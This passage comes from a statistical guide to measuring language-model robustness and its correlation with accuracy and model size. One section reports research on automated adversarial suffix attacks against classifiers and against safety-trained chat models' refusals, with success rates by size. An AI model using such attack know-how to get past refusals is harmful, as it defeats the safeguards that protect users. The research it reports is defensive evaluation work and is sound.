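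ToRR, a benchmark of ten datasets about reading tables, measures robustness by how little a question's score varies, so a question that a model always gets wrong counts as perfectly robust. Average performance and robustness correlate at 0.91 across the datasets. Results for 14 models on two of the datasets also allow a comparison between models on the same task. The correlation is 0.98 on WikiTableQuestions and −0.11 on FinQA, a set of financial questions. The FinQA correlation is negative because of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4% accuracy and the highest robustness of the 14, at 63%. Without it, the correlation is 0.61.

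### Models that always give the same answer

The same problem probably explains much of the negative correlation (r = −0.51) that Lunardi and colleagues found among their smaller models. Four of the 25 smaller models have identical accuracies on every test, and two others differ from those four by only one point on one test each. All six have an average accuracy of about 24%.

All six models score 23% on MMLU and 22% or 23% on RACE, a reading test with 11,949 questions. Random guessing would not produce these scores. On the 18,957 MMLU questions, a random guesser would score 25%, give or take 0.3 points. A model that always picks the same option would score exactly the share of questions for which that option is correct, which needn't be 25%. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) describes the same behaviour in small models that answer questions about images. Several of them chose the same position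 nearly every time, and their accuracy exactly matched the share of questions for which that position was correct.

If this is what happened, the six models have perfect consistency and 24% accuracy, and they supply 36 of the 150 points in the small-model group. Lunardi and colleagues suggested that weak models repeat an answer because they barely understand the question, but could not explain why the most consistent models were also the most often wrong. A constant answer would explain this. A few such models can reverse the sign of a correlation. For example, four invented models with accuracies of 40, 50, 60 and 70% and consistencies of 60, 65, 70 and 75% have a correlation of r = 1. Adding two models with 25% accuracy and 100% consistency changes r to −0.65.

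Size doesn't seem to be the reason for the constant answers. One of the six models, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma, scores 24%, while version 1.1 of that model, which is the same size, scores 59%. Another, a 12-billion-parameter base model with no training in following instructions, also scores 24%, while its instruction-tuned version scores 63%. So some of these models may have failed to follow the answer format.

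Task difficulty could explain some of the positive correlation among the larger models. They all scored between 88% and 95% on SciQ, a science test, and between 63% and 74% on RACE. Consistency was lowest on RACE. Pooling the tests would therefore produce a positive correlation even if accuracy and consistency were unrelated among models on the same test.

Analysts can check whether a model gives the same answer every time by counting how often it chooses each option. They must also decide how to handle replies that contain no readable answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) treats such a reply as disagreeing with everything, so that a model can't appear consistent by failing in the same way each time. *More Accurate, Less Human* excludes these replies on the grounds that they reflect a failure to follow instructions rather than a wrong perception.

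### Correcting agreement for chance

Several corrections try to remove the agreement that would occur anyway. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) rescales agreement so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. With g as the observed agreement and p₀ as the rate for uniform guessing, this is

(g − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

where p₀ is ½ for a yes-or-no judgement and ¼ for four options. This makes tests with different formats comparable, but a model that always picks the first option still scores 1. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) keeps the raw agreement and reports a measure of correctness beside it, precisely because a model that gives one label to everything agrees with itself.

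Cohen's kappa uses the model's own accuracy to set the baseline. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced it for comparing which images two classifiers get wrong, and the same formula can compare a model's results on original and altered questions. If the two accuracies are A and P and the errors fall independently, the share of questions on which both results are right or both are wrong will be

c = A·P + (1 − A)(1 − P)

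and kappa is (observed agreement − c) / (1 − c). With 95% accuracy on both versions, c is already 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 97% gives a kappa of 0.68. With 70% accuracy on both, c is 58%, and an agreement of only 87% gives nearly the same kappa, 0.69.

Kappa still depends on accuracy in some ways. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa is undefined if both accuracies are 100% and that its possible range shrinks when they differ. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, kappa can't exceed 0.35. A model that always gives the same answer also gets a kappa of 1 here, since it gets the same questions right both times.

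Romanou and colleagues record whether each answer is right or wrong and split the variance of these results into a part between questions and a part between versions of the same question. Brittleness is the second part divided by the total. The total is a(1 − a), where a is accuracy, so it becomes small as accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose two models each change between right and wrong on 3% of questions across two versions. Brittleness is 16% for a model with 95% accuracy and 4% for one with 70%. Romanou and colleagues found that brittleness was about half for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. They argue partly from this result that robustness should be treated as separate from mean performance, but the denominator of their score depends on mean performance.

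### Effective robustness

Instead of correcting for accuracy with a formula chosen in advance, an analyst can fit the usual relation between A and P and ask which models depart from it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, did this for 204 image classifiers. They fitted a line β to 78 standard models, predicting accuracy on a shifted test from accuracy on the original one. A model's effective robustness is the residual, its vertical distance from the line:

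ρ = P − β(A)

They fitted the line after converting each accuracy a to its logit, ln[a/(1 − a)], which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives one such line, based on their data, with a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49. For a classifier with 80% accuracy on the original images, the logit is 1.39, the predicted logit is 0.76 × 1.39 − 1.49 = −0.44, and the predicted accuracy is 39%. If the classifier actually scores 45% on the shifted images, its effective robustness is about 6 points. At 90% accuracy on the original images, the prediction is 54%. The drop in accuracy therefore shrinks from 41 to 36 points along this line, although every model on it has an effective robustness of zero.

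Most of the classifiers that Taori and colleagues tested were close to the line. Some of those trained on much more data were 1 or 2 points above it. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes were 6.7 points above it on average in a test of similar video frames, but they were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary classifiers they came from. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is P with a training change minus P without it. They consider a change useful only if relative robustness and the distance above the line are both positive.

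Effective robustness depends on the models and tests used to define the line. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits separate lines for classifiers trained on different image collections, because the prediction depends on which test counts as the original. One altered test that Taori and colleagues used consists of images that the classifier ResNet-50 had misclassified. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, and scores rose steeply above that point, so the line bends sharply there. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) requires a residual to exceed the standard deviation of the points used to fit the line, because a small residual may mean nothing.

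The method also works for language models. In the study by Kostić and colleagues, a straight line fitted to the 20 most accurate models predicts each one's accuracy on the reworded questions to within 2 points. GPT-5 Nano is the furthest below the line and Gemma 3 4B the furthest above, each by 1.8 points. The drop in points also singles out these two, but it ranks most of the strongest models as more fragile than average, even though they are close to the line.

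A least-squares line leaves residuals that have zero correlation with the variable it was fitted on. Effective robustness therefore can't show whether accuracy and robustness are correlated across the models that define the line, because the calculation has already removed any linear correlation. (Analysts can remove size from a score in the same way.)

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | What to watch for |
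|---|---|---|
| How often will the model be right on reworded questions? | P | It usually follows A closely, so a high correlation with A is not evidence of extra robustness |
| How many correct answers does rewording cost? | A − P | Models near the guessing rate have little to lose; use the average of A and P, not A, when correlating |
| What share of the model's ability does rewording cost? | (A − P) / (A − guessing rate) | Very noisy near the guessing rate |
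| Does the model give the same answer each time? | Consistency, reported with accuracy | Constant answers; the forced rise near 100% accuracy |
| On how many questions is the model right every time? | Share right in all versions | It can't exceed accuracy in any version |
| Did a change in training help more than its effect on accuracy would predict? | Effective and relative robustness | Depends on the models used to fit the line |

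*Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025) reports both consistency and the share of questions a model answers correctly in every version. Reporting both is useful because a model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly consistent but would get few questions right in every version.

An analyst correlating accuracy with robustness should choose the robustness measure before seeing the results, then check whether another reasonable measure gives a correlation with the same sign. If the sign changes, as it does for the 20 models above, the correlation depends on how robustness is measured, and there is no single pattern for model size to explain.

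Comparing models with equal accuracy avoids most of these problems. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 in its standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, which works through a problem before answering. Accuracy on clean questions was nearly identical in the two modes, but with keyboard typos added, the thinking mode lost 14.7 points on average, the most of any frontier system in the study. The formula for the drop therefore can't explain why the thinking mode lost more than the standard mode.

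## Whether larger models are more robust

Larger models are usually more accurate, so size will confound the correlation between accuracy and robustness if size, or something that varies with it, also affects robustness. Whether either does depends on how the input changes.

The link between size and robustness doesn't have to be strong to matter. If accuracy and robustness are related only through size, and both relations are linear, then

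r(accuracy, robustness) = r(size, accuracy) × r(size, robustness)

If the logarithm of model size correlates at 0.8 with accuracy and at 0.5 with robustness, size alone will produce a correlation of 0.40 between accuracy and robustness. Researchers often conclude that size does not reliably predict robustness. That can be true even when the correlation is 0.5, because size then explains only a quarter of the variation in robustness.

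### Adversarial attacks

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked models from two families, Pythia (14 million to 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The Pythia models were all trained in a consistent way on the same text, so size is nearly the only thing that differs between them. The researchers turned each model into a classifier by replacing its last layer, which left the smallest Pythia with 7.6 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on 20,000 examples of each task. An automated attack then added a short string to the end of each input to make the classifier fail. Among inputs the classifier originally got right, the attack success rate is the share it gets wrong after the attack, so a lower rate means a more robust model.

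| Task | Accuracy before the attack, smallest and largest Pythia | Attack success as size increases |
|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? | 86.1% and 95.5% | Falls from almost 100% to under 20% |
| Is this email spam? | 98.0% and 99.0% | Higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million |
| Is the first word longer than the second? | 87.6% and 96.0% | No visible benefit from size |

Howe and colleagues set the attack strength separately for each task, so success rates can be compared only within a task. For the same models, the relationship between size and robustness differed across all three tasks. The Qwen2.5 classifiers varied less. Larger ones were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on judging which of two replies is less harmful, but not on spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's enormous training set, much of it written by larger models, narrowed the differences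 between sizes.

The spam classifiers have similar accuracy before the attack at all sizes, which makes these results easier to interpret. Scoring only the items a model initially gets right can make a more accurate model look less robust, but here the smallest and largest classifiers are scored on nearly the same emails. Size also can't much confound the correlation between robustness and accuracy on spam, since it hardly affects accuracy there. It could still confound a correlation between robustness on spam and accuracy on a broader test, where larger models do much better.

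The trend was steadier in a test of whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 refuse harmful requests, with each larger model harder to attack than the one before. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the chat models had received and the classifiers had not. In their other experiments, larger classifiers needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, so the same amount of safety training may do more for a larger model. The scoring probably doesn't explain the trend. It counted only the requests a model had refused before the attack, which were 56% for the smallest model and 98% for the largest. The requests the smallest model refused were presumably the most obvious cases, which should have made it look more robust.

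If this explanation is right, size affects robustness mainly in combination with safety training. Size could then confound a comparison of chat models even though it would not confound the same comparison of their untuned versions. But the evidence comes from one model family and one task.

### Typos and other surface noise

Size helps most consistently with misspelt text. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six models on seven kinds of task in French, removing apostrophes or accents or adding keyboard typos. The stronger version of each change affected 5% or 10% of the words. The last column below divides the loss in accuracy by how far accuracy exceeded guessing, which averages about 33% on these tasks.

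| Model | Original accuracy | Loss in points | Share of accuracy above guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 74.0% | 1.8 | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.4% | 1.3 | 2.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.7% | 0.7 | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.4% | 1.3 | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.9% | 1.2 | 2.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.7% | 0.6 | 1.3% |

The loss shrinks with size in both families, however one expresses it. The losses are small, though. Only those of the two smaller Qwen3 models were statistically significant, and the losses of the smallest and largest Qwen3 models differ by about 37 of the 3,360 test questions.

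Yu and colleagues also evaluated the models' stated probabilities with the Brier score, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the right answer. The added typos raised the score by 0.018, 0.009 and 0.013 in the three Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, and by 0.011, 0.013 and 0.011 in the Gemma models. By that measure, larger models were not consistently more robust to the same typos.

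Romanou and colleagues found a similar trend in English. Among word-level changes such as typos and odd spacing, the most damaging lowered Qwen 3's score by an average of 9.3 points at 4 billion parameters, 8.5 at 8 billion and 7.5 at 32 billion. Llama 3.1 lost 9.4 points at 8 billion and 7.1 at 70 billion. These are modest improvements for an eightfold or ninefold increase in size, and GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost as much as the smallest Llama. Padding with stray characters hurt the middle-sized Qwen model by far the most, with losses of 7.2, 16.5 and 5.4 points from the smallest model to the largest.

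A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, and splitting familiar words in unusual places is another kind of surface noise. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that with such splits, Qwen3 lost 14.7% of its original score on multilingual question answering at 4 billion parameters and 10.8% at 14 billion, and describes the larger model as modestly more robust. But the original scores were 47.6 and 65.3, so both models lost about 7 points, and the larger model was more robust only when the loss is measured as a share of the original score.

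### Rewording and prompt format

The evidence on rewording is much weaker. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested each model on four versions of the prompt, which differed in phrasing, the order of the instructions, worked examples and framing. It measured the spread between each model's highest and lowest accuracy. The rank correlations between spread and model size across ten instruction-tuned models are shown below. A positive correlation means that larger models tended to be less stable.

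| Test | Correlation of size with spread |
|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | +0.47 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard academic questions) | +0.30 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | +0.26 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | +0.02 |
| AG News (topic of a news item) | −0.24 |

None of these is statistically significant, but that is not evidence that size has no effect. An approximate 95% interval for the largest correlation shows why. The usual method, Fisher's transformation, converts r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

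z = ½ · ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] = ½ · ln(1.474/0.526) = 0.515

standard error = 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√7 = 0.378

z ± 1.96 · 0.378 = −0.226 to 1.256

Converting back gives a correlation between −0.22 and 0.85. For rank correlations, the true interval is slightly wider. The results from these ten models are therefore compatible with larger models being anywhere from somewhat more stable to far less stable on this test. A study would need about 33 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.47.

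Individual models also have a large effect on the correlations. DeepSeek-R1-7B, which its developers trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, has the highest spread on all five tests, including 92 points on SST-2. Without it, the correlations run from −0.44 to +0.38, and the one for ARC-Challenge changes sign. The ten models span only 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters, so they are little help in comparing a 7B model with a 70B one.

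The audit includes three model families at two sizes each. The larger Gemma was less stable than the smaller one, with a bigger spread on all five tests. The larger Llama was never more stable than the smaller one, and the larger Qwen was more stable on three tests and less stable on two. If anything, these pairs are evidence against larger models being more robust, although a very small model may have a small spread because it has little accuracy to lose.

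*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) concludes that size alone does not reliably predict consistency. The study tested nine open models, from 7 to 405 billion parameters, using ten differently worded prompts, reordered answer options, and different random seeds, which affect how a model samples its output. On MMLU-Pro, Mistral Large (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 70B were each consistent with their own answers in 74% of comparisons, but Mistral's accuracy varied more, by 9.9 points against 6.3. Qwen2 7B, the smallest of the nine, was the most consistent across random seeds on that test, at 92.5%, compared with 83.3% for Llama 3.1 405B.

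Such pairs show that a larger model isn't always more robust. Larger models could still tend to be more robust, which would be enough for size to confound the correlation. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model, was also the only one whose accuracy varied by less than 5 points on all three tests.

A more controlled comparison gives mixed results too. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, fine-tuned a small and a large model from each of two families on the same 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 others with several prompt templates each. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct text. The gap between the best and worst template was 0.42 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and considerably smaller for one with 8 billion. For Qwen3, the gap was about the same with 0.6 billion parameters (0.31) as with 8 billion (0.34). The comparison doesn't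 fully isolate the effect of size, because the researchers adjusted all the parameters of the small models but used a method that needs less compute for the 8B ones.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that the best template differs from question to question. On average, the interaction between template and question accounted for 54% of the variability on individual questions. The gap between templates' average scores doesn't capture much of this, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. On size, Sadrieh cites earlier work by Cao and colleagues, in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters to 0.156 for the one with 70 billion.

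### New numbers and planted errors

*MGSM-Pro* tested models on school mathematics problems in nine languages, changing the names and numbers and adding an irrelevant sentence. It reports that the resulting drop in accuracy grows with model size in Gemma 3 but shrinks in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family.

| Model | Drop in all nine languages (points) | Share of original accuracy lost | Drop in English, Chinese, French and Japanese | Drop in the five African languages |
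|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.8 | 34% | 25.1 | 10.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.9 | 25% | 20.8 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.0 | 24% | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7 | 22% | 10.5 | 17.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8.7 | 11% | 5.5 | 11.2 |

The Gemma drop rises by only 0.2 points, much less than the uncertainty in the averages, and the change with size differs between language groups. Larger Gemma models lose fewer points in the four languages with plenty of training text but more in the five African languages, mostly because the 4B model starts at about 26% accuracy there and has little room to fall. As a share of original accuracy, the loss shrinks with size in both families. So the floor problem largely explains the disagreement between Gemma and GPT-OSS, and these results fit a moderate benefit from size better than the paper's conclusion that size and robustness are unrelated.

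Size seems to help most when the input contains a mistake that a good enough model can detect. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution, sometimes altered, to finish. They defined robustness as accuracy with the alteration divided by accuracy without it, and regressed it on the base-10 logarithm of model size. Each slope is therefore the gain in robustness from a tenfold increase in parameters.

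| Alteration | Slope |
|---|---|
| A wrong arithmetic result | 0.194 |
| A change of units | 0.065 |
| Missing steps | 0.031 |
| A false claim attributed to the problem's author | 0.026 |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 0.006 |

With an arithmetic error in the solution, Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 39%, while Qwen3 235B fell from 99% to 96%. The slope for arithmetic errors is slightly steeper, at 0.24, among the eight models with published sizes, so it doesn't depend on the sizes that Aravindan and Kejriwal guessed for the other five. The slope for extra steps is low because nearly every model already scored close to 1, so larger models had little room to do better.

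Recovering from a wrong sum is a mathematical skill, so it isn't surprising that models with more mathematical skill do better at it. Accuracy and this kind of robustness may correlate because both largely measure the same ability.

### Changes that alter the task

In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) changed what the model has to do by replacing the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", so that a model had to reject every other option. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93% across 16 models. Size did not reliably predict how far accuracy fell, but models trained to reason before answering lost much less.

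Talman (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed the nouns from questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Regardless of size, models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on one well-known dataset and only 14% to 29% on a harder one. The only exception was again a model that reasoned before answering. Talman argues that the accuracy models keep without the nouns mostly reflects cues in the dataset that give the answer away. If so, a high "robustness" score depends more on the dataset than on the model.

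Studies of less common measures haven't found a general effect of size either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stability with parameter count and layer count across 12 instruction-tuned models. Stability rose with size among some of the smaller models in two of three subject areas, but not consistently, and models of equal size often differed substantially.

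### The strongest models

Developers of the newest commercial models often don't publish their sizes, so researchers often use a measure of general capability instead. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, on office and software tasks after removing, adding or falsifying some of the information. The more capable models tended to lose a smaller share of their original score, but the trend was weak and not significant with ten models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point on the capability index, but on one of the two sets of tasks they lost 4.4% and 46.6% of their original scores.

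Comparing robustness with a capability index can't settle whether size is a confounder. The index combines scores on other tests, so the result is another correlation between accuracy and robustness, with the same possible explanations. The comparison does show that the strongest models of late 2026 still vary widely in robustness.

### Where size could confound

| Change to the input | What happens as models get larger | Probable effect of size on the accuracy–robustness correlation |
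|---|---|---|
| Typos and missing accents | Losses shrink modestly within families | Raises it |
| Arithmetic errors in a partial solution | Models keep much more of their accuracy | Raises it considerably |
| New numbers in mathematics problems | The share lost shrinks in both families tested; the points lost may not | Raises it if robustness is a share; unclear in points |
| Attacks on safety-trained chat models | Attacks succeed less often, in one family | Possibly raises it |
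| Attacks on ordinary classifiers | Depends on the task | Either direction, or none |
| Rewording and prompt format | No consistent pattern, with few models | Unproven |

Where the direction is reasonably clear, size raises the correlation, so it is more likely to exaggerate how much accuracy improves robustness than to create a false trade-off between them. There is less evidence that larger models are more fragile. It includes the spam classifiers, the Gemma pairs in the ten-model audit, and the synonym test by Kostić and colleagues, where the weakest models had little accuracy to lose.

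Most of the evidence in the table comes from comparing sizes within a family, which doesn't isolate size completely. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the Qwen2.5 models also differ in depth, width and pretraining settings, so trends across them are not effects of size alone. This is a serious problem for the claim that size causes robustness, but less serious for the suspicion of confounding, because a pretraining setting that varies with size can produce the same spurious correlation.

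An analyst who tests whether larger models are more robust in a particular set of models should report the confidence interval along with the correlation. If the interval runs from −0.22 to 0.85, a lack of significance doesn't justify leaving size out of the analysis.

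## Removing size from the correlation

To judge whether size explains a correlation between accuracy and robustness, an analyst needs to know how much correlation size alone would produce. If size is the only link between the two and each varies linearly with it, that amount is the product of their correlations with size, as a short derivation shows.

### The product rule

Let S be the logarithm of model size, A accuracy and R robustness, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the models. Suppose that

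A = a·S + u

R = b·S + v

where u and v stand for everything else that affects the two scores and are uncorrelated with S and with each other. For variables on this scale, a correlation is just the average of the products, so

r(A, S) = average of (a·S + u)·S = a

r(R, S) = average of (b·S + v)·S = b

r(A, R) = average of (a·S + u)·(b·S + v) = a·b

The terms with u or v average to zero, so the correlation between accuracy and robustness is the product of their correlations with size. If accuracy correlates with size at 0.9 and robustness at 0.8, they correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The rule holds exactly for the six invented models from the start, three at 7B and three at 70B. Their accuracy correlates with size at 0.951 and their consistency at 0.962, and the product is the 0.91 correlation between accuracy and consistency across all six.

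The product of accuracy's and robustness's correlations with size is small when robustness hardly varies with size. If accuracy correlated with size at 0.9 on every test for the ten models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, size alone would give accuracy and prompt spread a correlation of about +0.43 on MNLI, +0.01 on ARC-Challenge and −0.22 on AG News, even though the models are the same.

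### Partial correlation

A partial correlation is what remains between two variables after the part of each that a third variable predicts has been taken out. With size as the third variable, the formula is

r(A, R | S) = [r(A, R) − r(A, S)·r(R, S)] / √[(1 − r(A, S)²)·(1 − r(R, S)²)]

The numerator is the observed correlation minus the correlation the product rule predicts. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes the observed correlation as having two pathways, one through the third variable and one independent of it. The subtraction removes the pathway through the third variable. The denominator adjusts for the reduced variation left in each score once the third variable is accounted for.

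The same number comes out of three steps that need no special formula.

1. Regress accuracy on log size and keep the residuals. If the line predicts 70% for a 7B model and the model scores 76%, its residual is +6 points.
2. Regress robustness on log size and keep those residuals too.
3. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

This way is usually better in practice, because the analyst can plot the residuals and see which models are responsible for the result.

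If robustness, accuracy and size follow a joint normal distribution, the partial correlation equals the correlation among models of any one size. Otherwise it is a kind of average over sizes, so a negative relation among small models and a positive one among large models could cancel out.

### Twenty-four invented models

Suppose a researcher tests 24 models and finds that log size correlates with accuracy at 0.9 and with robustness at 0.8. The table shows what follows from two possible correlations between accuracy and robustness. All the numbers are invented.

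| Accuracy–robustness correlation | Expected from size alone | Partial correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | −0.41 to 0.41 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.46 | −0.73 to −0.06 |

For the second row, the calculation is

(0.60 − 0.72) / √(0.19 × 0.36) = −0.12 / 0.2615 = −0.459

The interval again comes from Fisher's transformation, with one change. Each variable removed costs one observation, so the standard error is 1/√(n − 4) instead of 1/√(n − 3):

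z = ½ · ln(0.541/1.459) = −0.496

standard error = 1/√20 = 0.224

z ± 1.96 · 0.224 = −0.934 to −0.058

Converting back gives an interval of −0.73 to −0.06 for the size-adjusted correlation. This treats the 24 models as independent, which models from the same family are not. The raw correlation of 0.60 has an interval of 0.26 to 0.81. So the correlation across the same 24 models is clearly positive before adjusting for size and negative afterward.

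The partial correlation is sensitive to small changes in the original correlations because its denominator is small. Size accounts for most of the variation in both scores, including 81% of the variance in accuracy, so the division turns a shortfall of 0.12 into a partial correlation of −0.46. If accuracy correlated with size at 0.8 instead of 0.9, the partial correlation would be −0.11.

When accuracy and robustness have correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with size, the raw correlation between them can't be lower than 0.46. It would be that low only if the partial correlation were −1, meaning that models more accurate than expected for their size were less robust than expected in exact proportion. In a set of models whose sizes vary this much, a positive raw correlation is therefore no evidence against a trade-off.

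### The same adjustment in a regression

Many papers report a multiple regression instead:

robustness = β₀ + β₁ · accuracy + β₂ · log size + error

The coefficient β₁ always has the same sign as the partial correlation, and the two are linked by

β₁ = r(A, R | S) × (standard deviation of robustness residuals) / (standard deviation of accuracy residuals)

Suppose that regressing on size reduces the standard deviation across the 24 models from 12 to 5.2 points for accuracy, and from 8 to 4.8 points for consistency, the measure of robustness. With a partial correlation of −0.46, β₁ = −0.46 × 4.8/5.2 = −0.42, so at a given size, each extra point of accuracy goes with about 0.4 points less consistency. This slope is often more useful to report than the partial correlation because it shows whether the relation is large enough to matter.

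The residual steps and the full regression are equivalent by the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that getting β₁ requires removing size only from accuracy. The partial correlation requires removing it from robustness too, and an analyst who skips that step will get −0.28 for these models instead of −0.46.

Regressing one set of residuals on the other also understates the standard error, because the software doesn't account for the lines already fitted to produce those residuals. By a formula in *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020), the usual standard error of β₁ would be about 4% too small here. The error grows as the analyst controls for more variables with the same few models.

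People often describe β₁ as the effect of accuracy "holding size constant". *Linear Model and Extensions* warns against taking this phrase too seriously, because "We cannot hold X₁ constant using pure linear algebra." The theorem holds for any table of numbers, however they arose, and calculating β₁ does not involve retraining a model at the same size to see how its robustness changes.

### What the two results mean for a trade-off

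We would expect a partial correlation of zero if size were the only link between accuracy and robustness, but this result doesn't establish that it is. The interval runs from −0.41 to 0.41, which allows a moderate relation in either direction. Two other influences could also cancel out. For instance, cleaner training data might raise both scores, while heavy practice on exam questions might raise accuracy and lower robustness. We can conclude only that the raw correlation of 0.72 is no evidence that accuracy makes models more robust.

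The value of −0.46 means that models that were more accurate than expected for their size tended to be less robust than expected for their size. A trade-off between robustness and accuracy would produce this pattern, which the raw correlation of 0.60 does not show. *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) gives an example of a similar reversal, in which a correlation of 0.5 becomes a regression coefficient of −0.17, and argues that this is not paradoxical because the two numbers describe different relations.

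Size alone can't explain a reversal if the relations are linear. *Factorization of the Partial Covariance in Singly-Connected Path Diagrams* (2020) proves that adjustment never changes the sign of a relation when at most one path connects any two variables in the causal diagram. If size were the only link between robustness and accuracy, their partial correlation would be zero apart from chance. A true value of −0.46 therefore requires a second link, which might be a kind of training that raises accuracy but lowers robustness, or another common cause, such as a developer's choice to focus on exam scores instead of varied prompts.

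Even if training that raises accuracy is the cause, the result applies only to the training these developers happened to choose, and the trade-off claim is broader than that.

The adjustment also depends on accurate model sizes and on the right form for the relationship between size and each measure. If a recorded size is wrong, or a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship, some of the influence of size remains in the residuals.

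### Curved relations

Accuracy usually rises quickly with size at first and then levels off. The next example has twenty invented models, four at each of five sizes.

| | 1B | 4B | 16B | 64B | 256B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 35% | 56% | 71% | 80% | 83% |
| Average consistency | 50% | 64% | 74% | 80% | 82% |

At each size, one model is above average on both scores, one is below average on both, and two are above on one and below on the other. Every model is 4 points from the average accuracy for its size and 3 points from the average consistency. The correlation within each size is therefore zero, and a good adjustment for size should give a correlation of zero too.

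| How the analysis removes size | Correlation that remains |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.95 |
| Straight line in the number of parameters | 0.91 |
| Two groups, up to 16B and above | 0.88 |
| Three groups: 1–4B, 16B, 64–256B | 0.71 |
| Straight line in log size | 0.58 |
| Ranks of all three variables | 0.09 |
| Log size and its square | 0 |
| Five groups, one for each size | 0 |

The straight line in log size fails because it predicts accuracy 6 points too high at both ends (1B and 256B) and 6 points too low in the middle (16B). Its predictions for consistency are too high and too low at the same sizes, so the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.58. An analyst who relied on this line would conclude that accuracy and robustness are correlated even among models of the same size.

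If the two curves bend in opposite directions, the leftover correlation is negative. Suppose the average consistencies were 58, 60, 66, 76 and 90%, so that most of the gains came at large sizes, and everything else stayed the same. The raw correlation would be 0.79, and the straight-line control would change it to −0.58. This resembles the reversal among the 24 models, even though accuracy and consistency are still unrelated at every size. Anyone inclined to read −0.46 as a trade-off should first plot both sets of residuals against size and look for a bend.

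Epidemiologists call this problem residual confounding. *Testing the Dose–Response Specification in Epidemiology*, a paper on lead exposure and children's IQ, gives the example of a curved relation between a mother's IQ and her child's. If researchers adjust for the mother's IQ with a straight line, the remaining errors will vary along the curve. *Misspecification of confounder-exposure and confounder-outcome associations leads to bias in effect estimates* compares several remedies. A squared term is easy to add, though its coefficient is hard to interpret. A spline, which fits a separate piece to each range of the variable, follows the true shape more closely. But 24 models are too few to fit many pieces, so one squared term is usually a sensible first check.

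### Ranks

A rank-based version replaces each model's accuracy, robustness and size with its position in the order from lowest to highest, then applies the same formula or residual steps. Taking the logarithm of size makes no difference here, because it doesn't change the order. Ranks also handle many curved relationships well, provided that the scores keep rising or keep falling with size. In the invented example, the correlation that remains after removing size with ranks is only 0.09.

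Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, note that rank adjustment can leave some confounding if the influences are additive on the original scale. Their study of 38 models is a useful real example because it reports the same estimate under several forms of control.

One study tested whether two models that write differently also make different mistakes. For each of 703 pairs of models, it measured how poorly the two models' answers to the same open-ended prompts compress together, after allowing for length and the characters used. It then measured how often both models chose the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, beyond what chance would produce. A negative correlation means pairs that write more differently share fewer mistakes.

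The suspected confounder was capability, not size. Tieman and Markou controlled for the pair's average accuracy and the gap between the two accuracies. They used ranks for the main variables throughout and varied only the form of these two controls.

| Control for capability | Average correlation | 95% interval | Benchmarks with a negative estimate |
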